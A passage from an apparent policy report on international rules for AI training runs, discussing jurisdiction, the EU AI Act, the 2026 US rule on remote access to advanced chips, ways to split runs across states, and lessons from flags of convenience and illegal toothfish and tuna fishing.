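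Under the effects doctrine, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. American courts have used this reasoning against foreign cartels that raised prices in the United States. The doctrine fits a training run less well because most of the harm would come later, when someone used the model. And if the possible harm is worldwide, every state has the same claim to jurisdiction.

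**Protection of the state.** A government may punish foreigners for certain acts abroad that threaten its security, traditionally spying and counterfeiting its currency. A government that believed a model could endanger its population might rely on this principle, but applying it to a commercial training run would be new.

| State | Basis for a claim | What it could do without help |
|---|---|---|
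| A (developer) | Nationality; territory, for work done there | Fine the developer or prosecute its managers |
| B (subsidiary) | Nationality; territory, for the contract | Fine the subsidiary or close it |
| C (cloud company) | Nationality | Order the company to cut off the customer |
| D (chips) | Territory | Enter the data centre and switch off the chips |
| E (weights) | Territory | Seize the server after the run |
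| Any other state | Effects or protection | Ban the model from its market, or impose sanctions |

### Which states could enforce their claims

The right to make a rule does not include the right to enforce it in another country. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it. State A could make the run a crime, but could not send inspectors to State D unless D agreed.

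Only D can physically stop the run. C comes closest to that power, since its cloud company can probably lock the customer out remotely. The United States and China already use nationality in a similar way. Richardson and colleagues note that both have laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

Such orders can subject a company to conflicting legal demands. In 1982 the United States tried to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding exports by foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Sensor, an American-owned company in the Netherlands, cited the ban as its reason for not delivering equipment for the Soviet Union, and its French customer sued. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver, finding that nationality, effects and protection of the state did not justify applying the American ban to a Dutch company. The United States lifted the ban later that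 year.

In the example, a court in B could do the same to the developer's subsidiary, and D could order the cloud company to honour its contract. A would still have power over the parent company's bank accounts and managers, though how much that matters depends on how much the developer still has in A.

### A law that follows the market

The European Union's AI Act avoids most of these questions by regulating sales. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If the developer in A sells its model to customers in Germany, the Act applies even if A, B, C, D and E are all outside the EU.

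The EU can enforce those duties without power over D. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to withdraw a model from the market.

But the Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could train a model in a French data centre, offer it only to customers outside Europe and face few of the Act's duties. An agreement that copied this design would make banned models less profitable, but it would not prohibit training them. It would also do little about a developer or government that wanted a model for its own use.

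### A law that follows the place of training

English copyright law depends on where training happens, as *Getty Images v Stability AI* showed in 2025. Getty, a photo agency, accused the London company Stability AI of copying its pictures to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Near the end of the trial, Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Suing an English company did not help Getty, since the law covers copying within the country.

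Getty also argued that Stability had brought an unlawful copy into the UK by making the finished model available there. This corresponds to a claim by E, the state that receives the weights. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that the law on importing unlawful copies could cover intangible things such as model weights, but it rejected the claim because the model did not store Getty's pictures and so was not a copy of them. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal against this part of the ruling, but not to reopen the abandoned claim about training.

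A treaty that banned possession of certain models could avoid that difficulty, because E would only have to show how someone had trained the model, not that it contained a copy of anything. But by then the developer could have sent more copies elsewhere.

The EU tries to regulate foreign training through access to its market. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its preamble says they should do so wherever the training took place. The Act covers models sold in the EU, but it is less certain how far the copyright duty applies to training done elsewhere, because the preamble does not bind courts by itself.

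### When renting was not an export

For years, American export law went by the location of the chips. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the cloud company sends the customer no goods, software or technology. If the chips had reached D legally, a customer from a country that could not buy them could still rent them.

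The legal location of a cloud training run became more important when the United States barred exports of advanced AI chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of such chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered chips that the entity would only rent.

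In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese companies could be a red flag. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the warning concerned possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. It was therefore unclear whether the warning covered ordinary commercial training.

### The American rule of November 2026

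The United States changed its approach with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on rented American chips. The main provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies.

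**The threshold.** The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of a chip's power:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, would also exceed it.

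To find how much training the threshold permits, divide it by 16 bits. The result is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, the time to reach 10^24 FLOP is:

10^24 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 39 days

The limit applies to the computing power a customer uses at any one time, but not to how long they use it. A Chinese developer could rent chips just below the threshold and match DeepSeek-R1's estimated training compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in about five months. 8-bit arithmetic could halve that time, because the chips perform twice as many operations per second for the same TPP. But a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than 50 years even in 8-bit arithmetic, so the threshold is a serious obstacle to frontier training. It would do much less to enforce the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft.

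A cloud company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among sites that work as one system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts the combined computing power of facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", including over digital links.

A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated cloud companies. If it used them for separate experiments, each data centre would be under the limit. If it connected them for a single run, the data centres would arguably count as linked, but each company might know only about its own.

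The rule covers customers with headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. If the developer in state A is Chinese, the rule still applies when it rents through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Using an independent middleman may not avoid the rule either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule applies to a data centre whose customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. This arrangement is harder to detect than a subsidiary because the customer may have no Chinese owner.

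A chip supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS included control partly to catch companies that reorganise or spin off a business to escape the headquarters test. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the law presumes the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. "Knowledge" also includes being aware that something is highly probable.

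The rule can apply to chips already installed in a data centre. If the data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. The data centre's operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this restriction (National Law Review, 2026).

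Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

Advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them. Recipients whose ultimate parent company is American are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it sent and to whom. Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

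BIS will consider applications for the data centre licences case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. The exemption requires a report to BIS and does not cover systems that generate new content. An internet company could therefore keep renting chips to rank videos, but someone would have to make sure it did not use them to train a chatbot.

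### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because BIS's authority over exports and transfers applies only to items sent to or located in a foreign country. An operator in Malaysia could need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, while an operator in Virginia would not need one under this rule.

In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a Cloud Security Act that would deal with part of this gap. It would let American cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These voluntary reports would give the government more information, but they would not make the rental subject to a licence.

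The rule also depends mainly on the customer's nationality. A British or Japanese developer would not need a licence under section 744.24 to rent 100,000 H100s in Norway for a frontier run. An AI agreement that used the same mechanism would have to cover developers from member states too, and distinguish forbidden training from other work on the same chips.

In the example, A, B, C, D and E could all be foreign countries, and under the rule the United States would still claim jurisdiction over the run because the chips depend on American technology. Although it cannot raid the data centre in D, it can bar anyone from supplying the operator with more chips. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tougher licensing.

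That threat works best against data centres that want to expand. An operator that already has enough chips for one important run might accept losing future supplies, especially if D's government supports it. Host governments may also want more control themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those records would help Malaysia enforce an AI agreement if it joined one.

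### The dispute over legal authority

BIS may not have the power to enforce every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers, and the Remote Access Security Act would add remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has not passed it.

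WilmerHale notes that BIS itself supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Congressional leaders approved three chip measures for the annual defence package in early December, but this bill was not among them (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

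BIS can argue that it is controlling the use of chips, not the rental service. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre, because the shipment is plainly an export. It is weaker when the chips stay in the same rack and only the customer changes. Calling that change a transfer stretches the ordinary meaning of "transfer", although export rules already restrict how buyers may use some goods.

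BIS also claims that the 2023 restriction always covered some rentals. On its reading, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS has told companies that broke this restriction to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past arrangements "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with guidance that cloud companies had relied on for nearly twenty years.

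A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the usual judicial review of agency rules, so a company might have to wait until the government penalised it before it could challenge them in court. Many suppliers will probably comply instead, because the Commerce Department decides whether they get their other licences.

An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring members to pass laws that expressly regulate rented computing power. Without such laws, a cloud company could argue that its government had no authority under domestic law to impose the treaty's rules on it.

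### How much Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies now commonly rent computing power abroad, which has sped up data centre construction in Southeast Asia, according to *美眾院出手堵雲端漏洞 阻陸企遠端存取禁運AI晶片*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. How much they rent in total is much less clear, because cloud companies rarely disclose what each customer rents.

Judging from the available figures, Chinese companies could be renting hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents abroad. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 2 million were in China at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million includes chips rented abroad. Both estimates are rough and they use different methods, so the difference of 800,000 does not measure how many chips are rented.

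Demand for more chips is high, judging by the licences ByteDance and Alibaba sought for Southeast Asia and by Jefferies' forecast of Nvidia's lost sales. Both concern chips that companies wanted or might have bought, so neither counts towards the number already in use.

The Wall Street Journal reported a case in June 2025 that closely resembles the run from A to E. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, first through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through a Malaysian company. The engineers then took the trained model's parameters back to China. At eight chips per server, the company had about 2,400 chips, which is three times the new threshold if they were H100s.

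The engineers' trip also shows that watching internet traffic would not be enough, because neither the training data nor the finished model had to cross a border over a network.

Renting can also be hard to tell apart from smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. An inspector who finds the chips in Singapore or Malaysia knows they haven't gone to China, but still needs the customer records to know who is using them.

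### Which rule a treaty could choose

The simplest treaty would cover only chips located in member states. Inspectors could visit those chips, and no member would have to regulate companies in another country. But a developer from a member state could rent chips in a non-member state without breaking the treaty's rules.

Adding members' cloud companies would close part of that gap. American companies account for nearly half the value of the foreign data centre projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, so US membership would matter a great deal. Host states might respond by favouring local operators or taking over American ones.

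A rule covering members' developers would apply to them abroad, no matter who owned the chips. It would need an ownership test to cover subsidiaries, and would lead to the kind of conflict that Sensor faced in the Netherlands. A rule on selling or possessing the model would add pressure only after training, when the model already existed.

A treaty could require every member to stop a training run if the developer, subsidiary, cloud company, chips or recipient of the weights came under that member's jurisdiction. Several states could then forbid the same run. This would not create the unfairness of taxing one profit in several countries, which tax treaties avoid by dividing the right to tax it. If only the cloud company's home state had joined, it would order the company to refuse the work even though the chips were in another country. A developer that wanted to avoid the ban would have to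 find a non-member state for every role.

It is harder for two states to share the power to approve training runs than to share a ban on them. Under Belfield's scheme, which allows supervised frontier training, A might approve a run that D considered unsafe. The treaty would have to specify whether one state's approval was enough. A sensible division would have A check the developer's safety plans and D check the chips, with either able to stop the run. Otherwise each regulator might assume the other was doing the checks.

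Each training run needs a single location for statistical purposes, even if the law does not require one. Counting a run where its chips are would avoid double counting and show how much training had moved to non-member states. Investigators should also record the developer's nationality, because a member state's company that trains abroad calls for a different remedy than a non-member state's company that has taken its customers.

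### A run split between several states

A developer could also divide the run among data centres in several states. In some forms of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the others, whereas chips in a single cluster exchange results constantly. Less communication makes it more practical to use distant sites, though it can make training less efficient.

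Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer divides a run of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP equally among sites in four states. Each site performs 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If every state counts only the computation on its own territory, all four will find the run legal even though the full run is more than three times the limit.

Members would have to count all the operations used to train a model, wherever they took place. The same rule should apply if the developer used sites in different states one after another, copying the partly trained model from each site to the next. Otherwise the developer could restart the count from zero at every border.

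Cloud companies would need to ask customers which other sites they were using and report the answers to a shared registry. Customers could lie, so inspectors would also have to compare contracts, chip use and traffic between sites. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Repeated transfers of that size could suggest that a training run was split between sites, even if encryption hid their contents, though the developer could compress them or send them less often.

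If three of the four sites were in member states, those states could refuse to do their share once they knew the total. The site in the non-member state could still finish the run alone, but without more chips it would take about four times as long.

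## Flags of convenience and fishing outside regional agreements

Shipping companies have long divided one business among many countries. A Greek owner can hire a Filipino crew, finance the ship in London and charter it to a trader in Singapore, while on paper the ship belongs to a company in Liberia. International law gives most of the power over a ship to the state whose flag it flies, and in practice the owner chooses that state. Fishing companies have used this freedom to avoid catch limits, so their history shows what happens when an activity changes its legal home without physically moving.

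### Why a ship answers to its flag state

No state has territory on the high seas, so a ship there needs a nationality for any country's law to apply to it. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. With a few exceptions, such as piracy, only that state has jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas. A patrol crew from another country that sees the ship break a rule generally cannot board it without the flag state's consent.

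The convention lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but does not define one. According to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a page by the IMO, the UN agency for shipping, the link is meant to help flag states carry out their duties more effectively. Those duties include controlling the ship in administrative, technical and social matters.

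The requirement for a genuine link between a ship and its flag state is weak. Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa, and argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because no genuine link existed. In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states cannot use the requirement to challenge whether a registration is valid. The United Nations (1986) adopted a convention in Geneva to strengthen the link, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect.

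Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork. The owner sets up a company in the new state or appoints an agent there, registers the ship and removes it from the old register. The ship can be anywhere at the time, and it keeps its crew, managers and customers. The owner may not have to deal with an office in the flag state, since companies in Virginia run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

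### How much of the world's fleet uses open registries

An open registry accepts ships whose owners have little or no connection with the registry's country. The ten largest held 55% of the world's merchant tonnage in 2025, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025), from the German shipping research institute ISL.

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the world's three largest ship registers. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists their capacity at the start of 2026 as 447, 350 and 318 million deadweight tons, a measure of how much ships can carry. Together they hold about 45% of the world total of 2.5 billion. Greek owners have the largest fleet, but only 562 of their 5,124 ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025, according to UN figures reported by To Vima.

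An open registry is not necessarily lax. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that Liberia is on the top-tier safety lists of port inspectors in both Europe and Asia. In June 2025 an American pressure group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme found no tankers in the Liberian fleet that it suspected of carrying Iranian oil. Large registries have reason to protect their reputations, because ships under a badly regarded flag face more inspections and delays. An owner who wants to avoid the rules is more likely to look for a small registry with few respectable customers.

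### What happens when a registry removes ships

RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* that after Western sanctions on Russian and Iranian oil, Panama removed hundreds of sanctioned ships from its register, which pushed their owners towards smaller registries. Many owners then claimed flags they had no right to fly. The International Maritime Organization listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025 and 580 by mid-2026, according to an analysis by Windward, a maritime data company, reported in The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries, some operating in the name of countries that have no international ship registry and others imitating real ones.

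A ship flying a false flag is legally stateless, so no flag state protects it and other countries can board it. *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Western navies intercepted nine such tankers in just over eight weeks around the start of 2026. Windward then expected at least 120 falsely flagged tankers to move to the Russian flag within months. It counted about 60 tankers doing so in the first half of the year.

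RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* describes frequent changes of flag as peaking in 2025. They have since become less common, and Windward recorded 26% fewer in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. Windward thinks the seizures encouraged owners to keep one false identity for longer, and some registries also acted against repeated changes. The decline therefore does not mean that the ships have gone back to obeying the rules.

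Tankers that move to Russia's registry pose a different problem from those that use a poor country's. A small state may lack the staff to supervise ships, and money or pressure can sometimes get it to remove them. Russia is able to control its tankers but wants them to keep trading. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* argues that other countries may refuse to recognise a flag if the state behind it is unwilling to control its ships. That would go further than the *Saiga* ruling seems to allow, and boarding a Russian-flagged ship is riskier than boarding a stateless one. The UN shipping agency is preparing guidelines on registration, but they will not be binding, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

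### Why catch limits attract outsiders

Fish that cross the high seas do not belong to any one country, so states manage many stocks through regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs). An RFMO's limits bind its members, and each member must apply them to the ships that fly its flag. A ship that switches to a non-member's flag can keep fishing the same stock in the same place.

When members of a regional agreement limit their catch, fishing outside the agreement becomes more profitable for two reasons. The fish that members leave in the sea are easier for others to catch, and the smaller legal supply raises the price. In fuel markets, a coalition's restraint lowers the price instead, because its members buy less fuel.

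Officials call all fishing that escapes the limits illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. The part that corresponds to leakage is fishing on the high seas under the flag of a state that never accepted the limits. IUU fishing also includes cheating, where a member's vessel exceeds its quota, and poaching, where a vessel of any nationality fishes without permission in waters where a coastal state controls fishing, up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

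### Patagonian toothfish

Toothfish live in deep water around the islands of the Southern Ocean, and restaurants in Japan, the United States and Europe pay high prices for them. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets the catch limits. Longline fishing boats arrived in large numbers in the mid-1990s, many without a licence.

Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing peaked in 1997, when IUU vessels caught about 35,000 tonnes, or four times the licensed quota, according to Österblom and Bodin (2012), in *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing*. That catch was worth over $150 million. Roughly four of every five tonnes therefore came from vessels outside the quota, so the limits clearly did little to protect the fish that year. These figures do not give a leakage rate, because nobody knows how much the licensed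 vessels would have caught without limits.

Later estimates are much lower:

| Period | Estimated IUU catch (tonnes) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 1996/97 | 32,673 | CCAMLR |
| 1999/2000 | 8,500 | CCAMLR |
| 1999/2000 | 21,500–33,800 | TRAFFIC |
| 2003 | 10,070 | CCAMLR area, official |
| 2004 | 2,622 | CCAMLR area, official |
| 2006/07 | 3,615 | CCAMLR |
| Average year since 2016 | under 250 | COLTO |

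The first figure is CCAMLR's, as cited by COLTO, an association of licensed toothfish companies. TRAFFIC, which monitors wildlife trade, published its own estimate alongside CCAMLR's, and World Fishing reported the fall between 2003 and 2004. CCAMLR has made no official estimate since 2011, so COLTO worked out the last figure from prices and surveillance. COLTO's members have an interest in telling customers that the problem is solved, though it also reports that nobody has seen a listed IUU vessel in the area for several years.

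All these figures are rough. *Patagonian Toothfish* (Miller 2004), a paper by a CCAMLR official, explains the commission's method. Its scientists took the daily catch of the nearest legal fishery, multiplied it by the days an unlicensed vessel probably fished on each voyage and the number of voyages it made in a year, and added up the results for the vessels they knew about. They could not properly count vessels that nobody reported. TRAFFIC instead used trade records, which can count the same fish twice if a country imports it for processing and then re-exports it. Customs officers also confuse toothfish with sea bass.

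Government totals for the 1990s vary too. In 1999 a New Zealand minister put the IUU catch at over 90,000 tonnes in three years, more than twice the regulated catch, according to Scoop's *New Controls Against Illegal Fishing*. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean* gives 80,960 tonnes over six years, slightly less than the legal catch of 83,696. The decline since the 1990s is still too large to be only measurement error.

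### How the toothfish fleet adapted

Much of the early IUU catch was cheating and poaching, not leakage. Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues (2010), in *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, collected 147 public records of suspected IUU activity by 72 vessels between 1995 and 2009. In the first five years, two CCAMLR members, Argentina and Chile, accounted for 40% of the flags. By the last five years most vessels had moved to non-members:

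| Period | Most common flags | Recorded changes of name or flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–99 | Argentina 24%, Belize 21%, Chile 16%, Panama 13% | 1 |
| 2000–04 | Uruguay 23%, Russia 13% | 5 |
| 2005–09 | Togo 38%, Equatorial Guinea 23%, China 8%, North Korea 8% | 26 |

Uruguay and Russia were members, but China joined the convention only after the incidents in these records. More patrols in the last period may explain some of the extra name and flag changes, since inspectors saw the same vessels more often.

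Typically, several vessels took up a new flag within a short time and then left it, presumably because the flag state had removed them under pressure. The next flag state was usually less able to control them. The flag states' average score on a combined index of the rule of law, corruption and the quality of government, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, fell by about 1.7 points over the period. Their scores for political stability fell much less. The owners seem to have looked for governments that would not interfere with them but were unlikely to collapse.

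The poachers also changed where they fished and sold their catch. Patrols drove them out of British, French and Australian waters and onto the high seas, where CCAMLR's inspectors had no right to board non-members' vessels. Enforcement thus turned some of the poaching into leakage, though the catch was much smaller. In the late 1990s, Port Louis in Mauritius received 69% of the recorded IUU landings and Walvis Bay in Namibia 23%. After both ports closed to IUU catches, vessels used ports in Asia and East Africa or transferred their fish to cargo ships at sea.

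### The catch documentation scheme

CCAMLR adopted its catch documentation scheme for toothfish in 1999, and the scheme took effect in May 2000. It tracks the catch rather than the vessel. A vessel needs its flag state's permission to catch toothfish, and when it lands the fish or transfers them to another ship, a document stating where they came from must go with them. Officials check the document again at export, and members refuse imports without valid papers.

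The scheme covers toothfish caught anywhere in the world, because otherwise a captain could claim to have caught Antarctic fish just north of the boundary. If a captain reports fishing on the high seas outside the area, an importing country can ask the flag state for satellite records of the vessel's position. Non-members can join on the same terms as members, which made the scheme easier to defend under world trade rules.

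The strength of CCAMLR's catch documentation scheme for toothfish came from a concentrated market. Japan, the United States, the European Community and China, all participants in the scheme, bought about 90% of the toothfish in world trade, and CCAMLR members supplied over 90%, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Trade related measures to combat unregulated fishing*. Fish with papers sold for much more than fish without them, so some traders forged documents. In response, CCAMLR developed an electronic version that officials could check against each other's records.

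Österblom and Bodin find that the IUU catch fell by about 90% or more after CCAMLR and its members introduced their controls, while licensed catches stayed generally stable. They doubt that weaker demand caused the fall. CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world’s first catch document scheme* supports their view, reporting that prices rose from around $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to around $30 today.

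It is harder to say how much of the fall was due to the documents. By CCAMLR's estimates, the catch had already dropped by 74% by the 1999/2000 season, which was nearly over when the scheme began. France and Australia had arrested 18 vessels around their islands between 1997 and 1999, and stocks in South African waters had collapsed. If TRAFFIC's higher estimate is right, there was little early decline, and the scheme accounts for more of the fall.

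The sharp drop from 2003 to 2004 came after the scheme started, and the US fisheries agency attributed it largely to import controls. But in 2003, patrol ships from several countries also chased the *Viarsa 1* for 7,200 km and arrested it. Miller wrote at the time that the reasons for the decline were not entirely clear. Most plausibly, arrests made fishing near the islands too risky, and the documents made the remaining catch less profitable. The last few known vessels disappeared only after Interpol circulated notices about them. COLTO reports that all of them have since been arrested or sunk.

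### Atlantic tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) aimed its measures at flag states. In 1992 it introduced a document for traded bluefin tuna, which let importing members see how much non-members' vessels were catching. In 1995 it warned Belize, Honduras and Panama that they could face trade restrictions. A year later, ICCAT (1996) noted that Belize had not replied and that Honduras had replied but done nothing, and recommended that members ban bluefin imports from both. A ban on Panama followed at the start of 1998, after a grace period.

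The bans got those governments to join ICCAT. Panama joined in 1998, and the commission soon lifted the ban against it. Honduras and Belize joined later. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Equatorial Guinea and Cambodia then faced bans on their bluefin or bigeye tuna. Equatorial Guinea was already a member, so membership alone had not made it control its vessels. At its 2002 and 2003 meetings, ICCAT imposed bans on Sierra Leone, Bolivia and Georgia and lifted several older ones. NOAA's *Final Rule to Implement Trade Restrictive Measures* (2004) put those changes into American law.

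This sequence looks much like the one for toothfish. Of the nine flag states that ICCAT named, all but Bolivia also appear in Österblom and colleagues' toothfish records. The overlap suggests that a limited number of registries served fishing companies of this kind, though it does not prove that the same vessels moved from one flag to the next. ICCAT had to deal with the nine states one at a time, which took about seven years. Six of them were ICCAT members by the end of 2024, according to its *Report for biennial period, 2024-25* (2025).

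The effect on the tuna catch is less certain than for toothfish. The 2009 study *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* concludes that ICCAT's trade documents significantly reduced unreported tuna catches in the central Atlantic. But the decline it shows in the western part comes from a drop in the upper bound on those catches, not from a direct count. In the eastern part, off West Africa, illegal fishing of all kinds seems to have increased steadily.

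Bringing vessels into the agreement did not guarantee that they would respect its limits either. ICCAT's scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes of bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean in 2007, when the limit was 29,500 tonnes. Members' fleets took most of that catch, so by then cheating was a bigger problem for bluefin than leakage.

### From flag-state duties to port controls

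Governments also tried to close the gap by treaty, starting with rules for flag states. The FAO Compliance Agreement of 1993 forbids a state to let its vessels fish on the high seas unless it can control them effectively. If another state has suspended a vessel's licence for breaking conservation rules, the new flag state generally cannot authorise it to fish there until the suspension ends. This rule addresses reflagging, but it binds only states that ratify the agreement, and states whose registries earned money from such vessels had little reason to ratify. The agreement did not get the 25 ratifications it needed to take effect until 2003, six years after the peak in toothfish poaching.

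The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 restricted fishing of stocks that cross the high seas. Where a regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO) has set limits on such a stock, only its members and states that agree to apply the limits may fish it. A state that does neither still has a duty to cooperate and may not authorise its vessels to fish the stock. Inspectors from an RFMO's members can also board a vessel from a state that has joined the Agreement but not the RFMO.

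An equivalent rule for AI would let a state host frontier training only if it accepted the agreement's limits. But the Fish Stocks Agreement binds only its parties, so a state outside both that treaty and the RFMO can still claim the older freedom to fish. Togo and Equatorial Guinea became the main flags for toothfish vessels after the treaty took effect in December 2001, which suggests that the rule was not enough on its own to deter the last registries.

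RFMOs then began to publish lists of vessels. Members may not license a vessel on CCAMLR's list, allow their own ships to exchange cargo with it or, in general, let it into their ports. The listing still applies if the vessel changes flag, as long as inspectors can recognise it under a new name, which permanent hull numbers help them do. In 2002 ICCAT went further and introduced a list of authorised vessels. Members could then reject tuna from any large vessel not on the list, without inspectors first having to catch it fishing illegally.

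CCAMLR lists vessels for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing only by consensus, so a member can protect its own ships. In 2020 Russia blocked the listing of the *Palmer*, a Russian vessel that a New Zealand aircraft had photographed in a closed area. For the 2025/26 season, CCAMLR has separate lists for members' and non-members' vessels, and a measure on nationals who take part in such fishing.

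The newest treaty, the Port State Measures Agreement, took effect in June 2016. A foreign fishing vessel has to ask permission before it enters a port and say what it has on board. If there is sufficient proof of illegal fishing, the port must keep the vessel out or admit it only for inspection. Officials who turn a vessel away have to tell other governments. A port has power over any ship that enters, whatever its flag, so the agreement avoids the main weakness of the earlier treaties.

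Most of the decline in toothfish poaching happened more than a decade before the 2016 agreement on port controls, so the agreement cannot explain it. When Mauritius closed Port Louis to the poaching vessels and Namibia closed Walvis Bay, voyages became longer and more expensive, but the owners found other ports. About 80 parties, counting the European Union as one, have joined the agreement, so these vessels have fewer ports to use. Owners can still get around it by transferring fish at sea from an unlicensed vessel to a cargo ship, which can bring it into port among legal catches.

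### How AI compares

An AI company can change its place of incorporation about as easily as a shipowner can change flags. Its computing equipment is much harder to move, and the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre are visible in satellite images. Every data centre also stands on some state's territory, so AI development has no equivalent of the high seas, where only a distant registry has authority.

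The state that hosts a data centre therefore has the powers of a coastal state, and the toothfish case suggests those powers matter. But Australia and France arrested vessels partly to protect their own licensed fleets. A non-member state that hosts a data centre earns money from it, so its motives may be closer to those of a state that runs an open registry.

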